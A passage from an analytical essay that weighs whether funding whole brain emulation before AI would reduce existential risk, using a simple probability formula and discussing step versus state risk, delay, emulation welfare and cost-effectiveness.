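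### Which inputs people dispute

Optimists put $E$ low because emulations would start with human motives and people would know roughly what to expect from them. They put $B$ low because they expect emulated researchers to be careful and capable. Under Eth's condition about neuromorphic AI, $n$ is zero or negative, and if emulation first is safer, any positive $s$ is enough.

Some sceptics accept that a faithful emulation would be safe but think $n$ is much larger than $s$, because researchers would produce useful partial models long before they could copy a person. Salamon shares some of this doubt. She says faster computers, better brain imaging and more computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she is least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first.

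*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes almost every step. It questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy than well-tested AI. If they would not be, $B$ would be close to $A$. If the two are equal, emulation first is always more dangerous, because it adds $E$ and gains nothing. But the paper's estimate of the value of funding assumes a 10-point reduction in risk where emulations are useful, almost three times the 3.6 points in the example above. It is pessimistic about funding mainly because emulation would probably arrive too late, which puts $s$ at about 3 in 100,000 for a \$100 million programme on its figures.

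Bostrom's own conditions for promoting emulation correspond fairly closely to these disputes. The strategy is most attractive to someone who:

- is very pessimistic about people making AI safe, which means a high $A$;
- isn't too worried about neuromorphic AI, a later AI transition, or a world with many competing powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at around the same time, so that a push could change which comes first;
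- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing now looks hard to meet, since most forecasts put emulation well after potentially dangerous AI. A halt in AI development could change that. If fairly powerful AI exists when the halt begins, the world has already taken part of the risk, and $A$ and $B$ should cover only the more powerful AI still to come.

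### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each transition as a single danger that ends once the world is through it. Bostrom calls this a *step risk*, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He contrasts it with a *state risk*, which grows with time, like a soldier's risk of being shot while his head is above the parapet. A world of emulations could have serious state risks, such as wars between clans or a coup by whoever owns the saved files. If the risk during this period is $R$, the total becomes

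$$E + (1-E)\,[R + (1-R)B].$$

With the illustrative numbers, an $R$ of just over 4% cancels the advantage of emulation first. A long period in which emulations carefully prepare for AI might therefore lower $B$ but still do more harm than good.

Delay also affects the direct path. Bostrom gives strong reasons to think that AI would be safer if it came a few decades later, because researchers would have had more time to learn how to control it. An attempt at emulation could shorten that time even if it never produced an emulation or a neuromorphic AI. The memo estimates that a \$100 million programme would shorten it by 0.8 days. If an extra year of preparation lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point, losing those 0.8 days would raise the risk by about 22 in a million. That is seven times the memo's estimate of the programme's benefit, though less than the 90 in a million that follows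 from the more generous assumptions about a treaty. The benefit and the harm are both so small and uncertain that it is hard to be confident which is larger.

Delaying AI also carries risk, because AI that went well could protect people from pandemics, asteroids and wars. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument from Kenzi Amodei that these dangers may be larger than Bostrom assumes. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, so something may usually stop civilisations from spreading through space. Runaway AI is a poor explanation, because the AI itself would probably spread and be visible. The argument is very speculative, since the obstacle could be that life rarely begins. Bostrom also notes that people alive today have a selfish reason to prefer speed, because most of them will die within a century unless technology advances enough to save them.

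A single probability of catastrophe also ignores how good or bad the surviving worlds are. Salamon counts totalitarianism as a stable outcome alongside extinction, but someone estimating $E$ might count only extinction. Suppose emulation also brings a 5% chance of permanent dictatorship, which someone regards as half as bad as extinction. Counting this as an extra 2.5 percentage points of $E$ raises the total for emulation first from 16.4% to 18.6%. Dictatorship is also possible on the direct path, so a fair comparison would add it to $A$ too.

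The welfare of emulations could matter even more. The formula counts a world as a success if AI is under control and biological people are safe, even if companies own billions of emulated workers who wish they had never existed. It also leaves out how much better a world would be if its emulations were happy. Someone who gives emulations the same moral weight as other people could therefore reject the safer path because emulations would be treated badly, or accept a somewhat riskier path because of the good lives it would create.

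Finally, lowering the risk a little doesn't show that emulation research is the best use of the money. With $s = 0.05$ and $n = 0.01$, the attempt in the example reduces the total risk by 0.08 percentage points. If the same money spent directly on AI safety lowered $A$ from 20% to 19.9%, it would do more good, and nobody would have to emulate a person first. The benefit also grows much more slowly than the spending. By the memo's estimates, \$10 million of emulation research would lower the risk by about 1.5 in a million, \$100 million by 3 in a million, and \$1 billion by 5 in a million. The author thinks that spending \$10 million might be worthwhile but that spending \$1 billion would not be.
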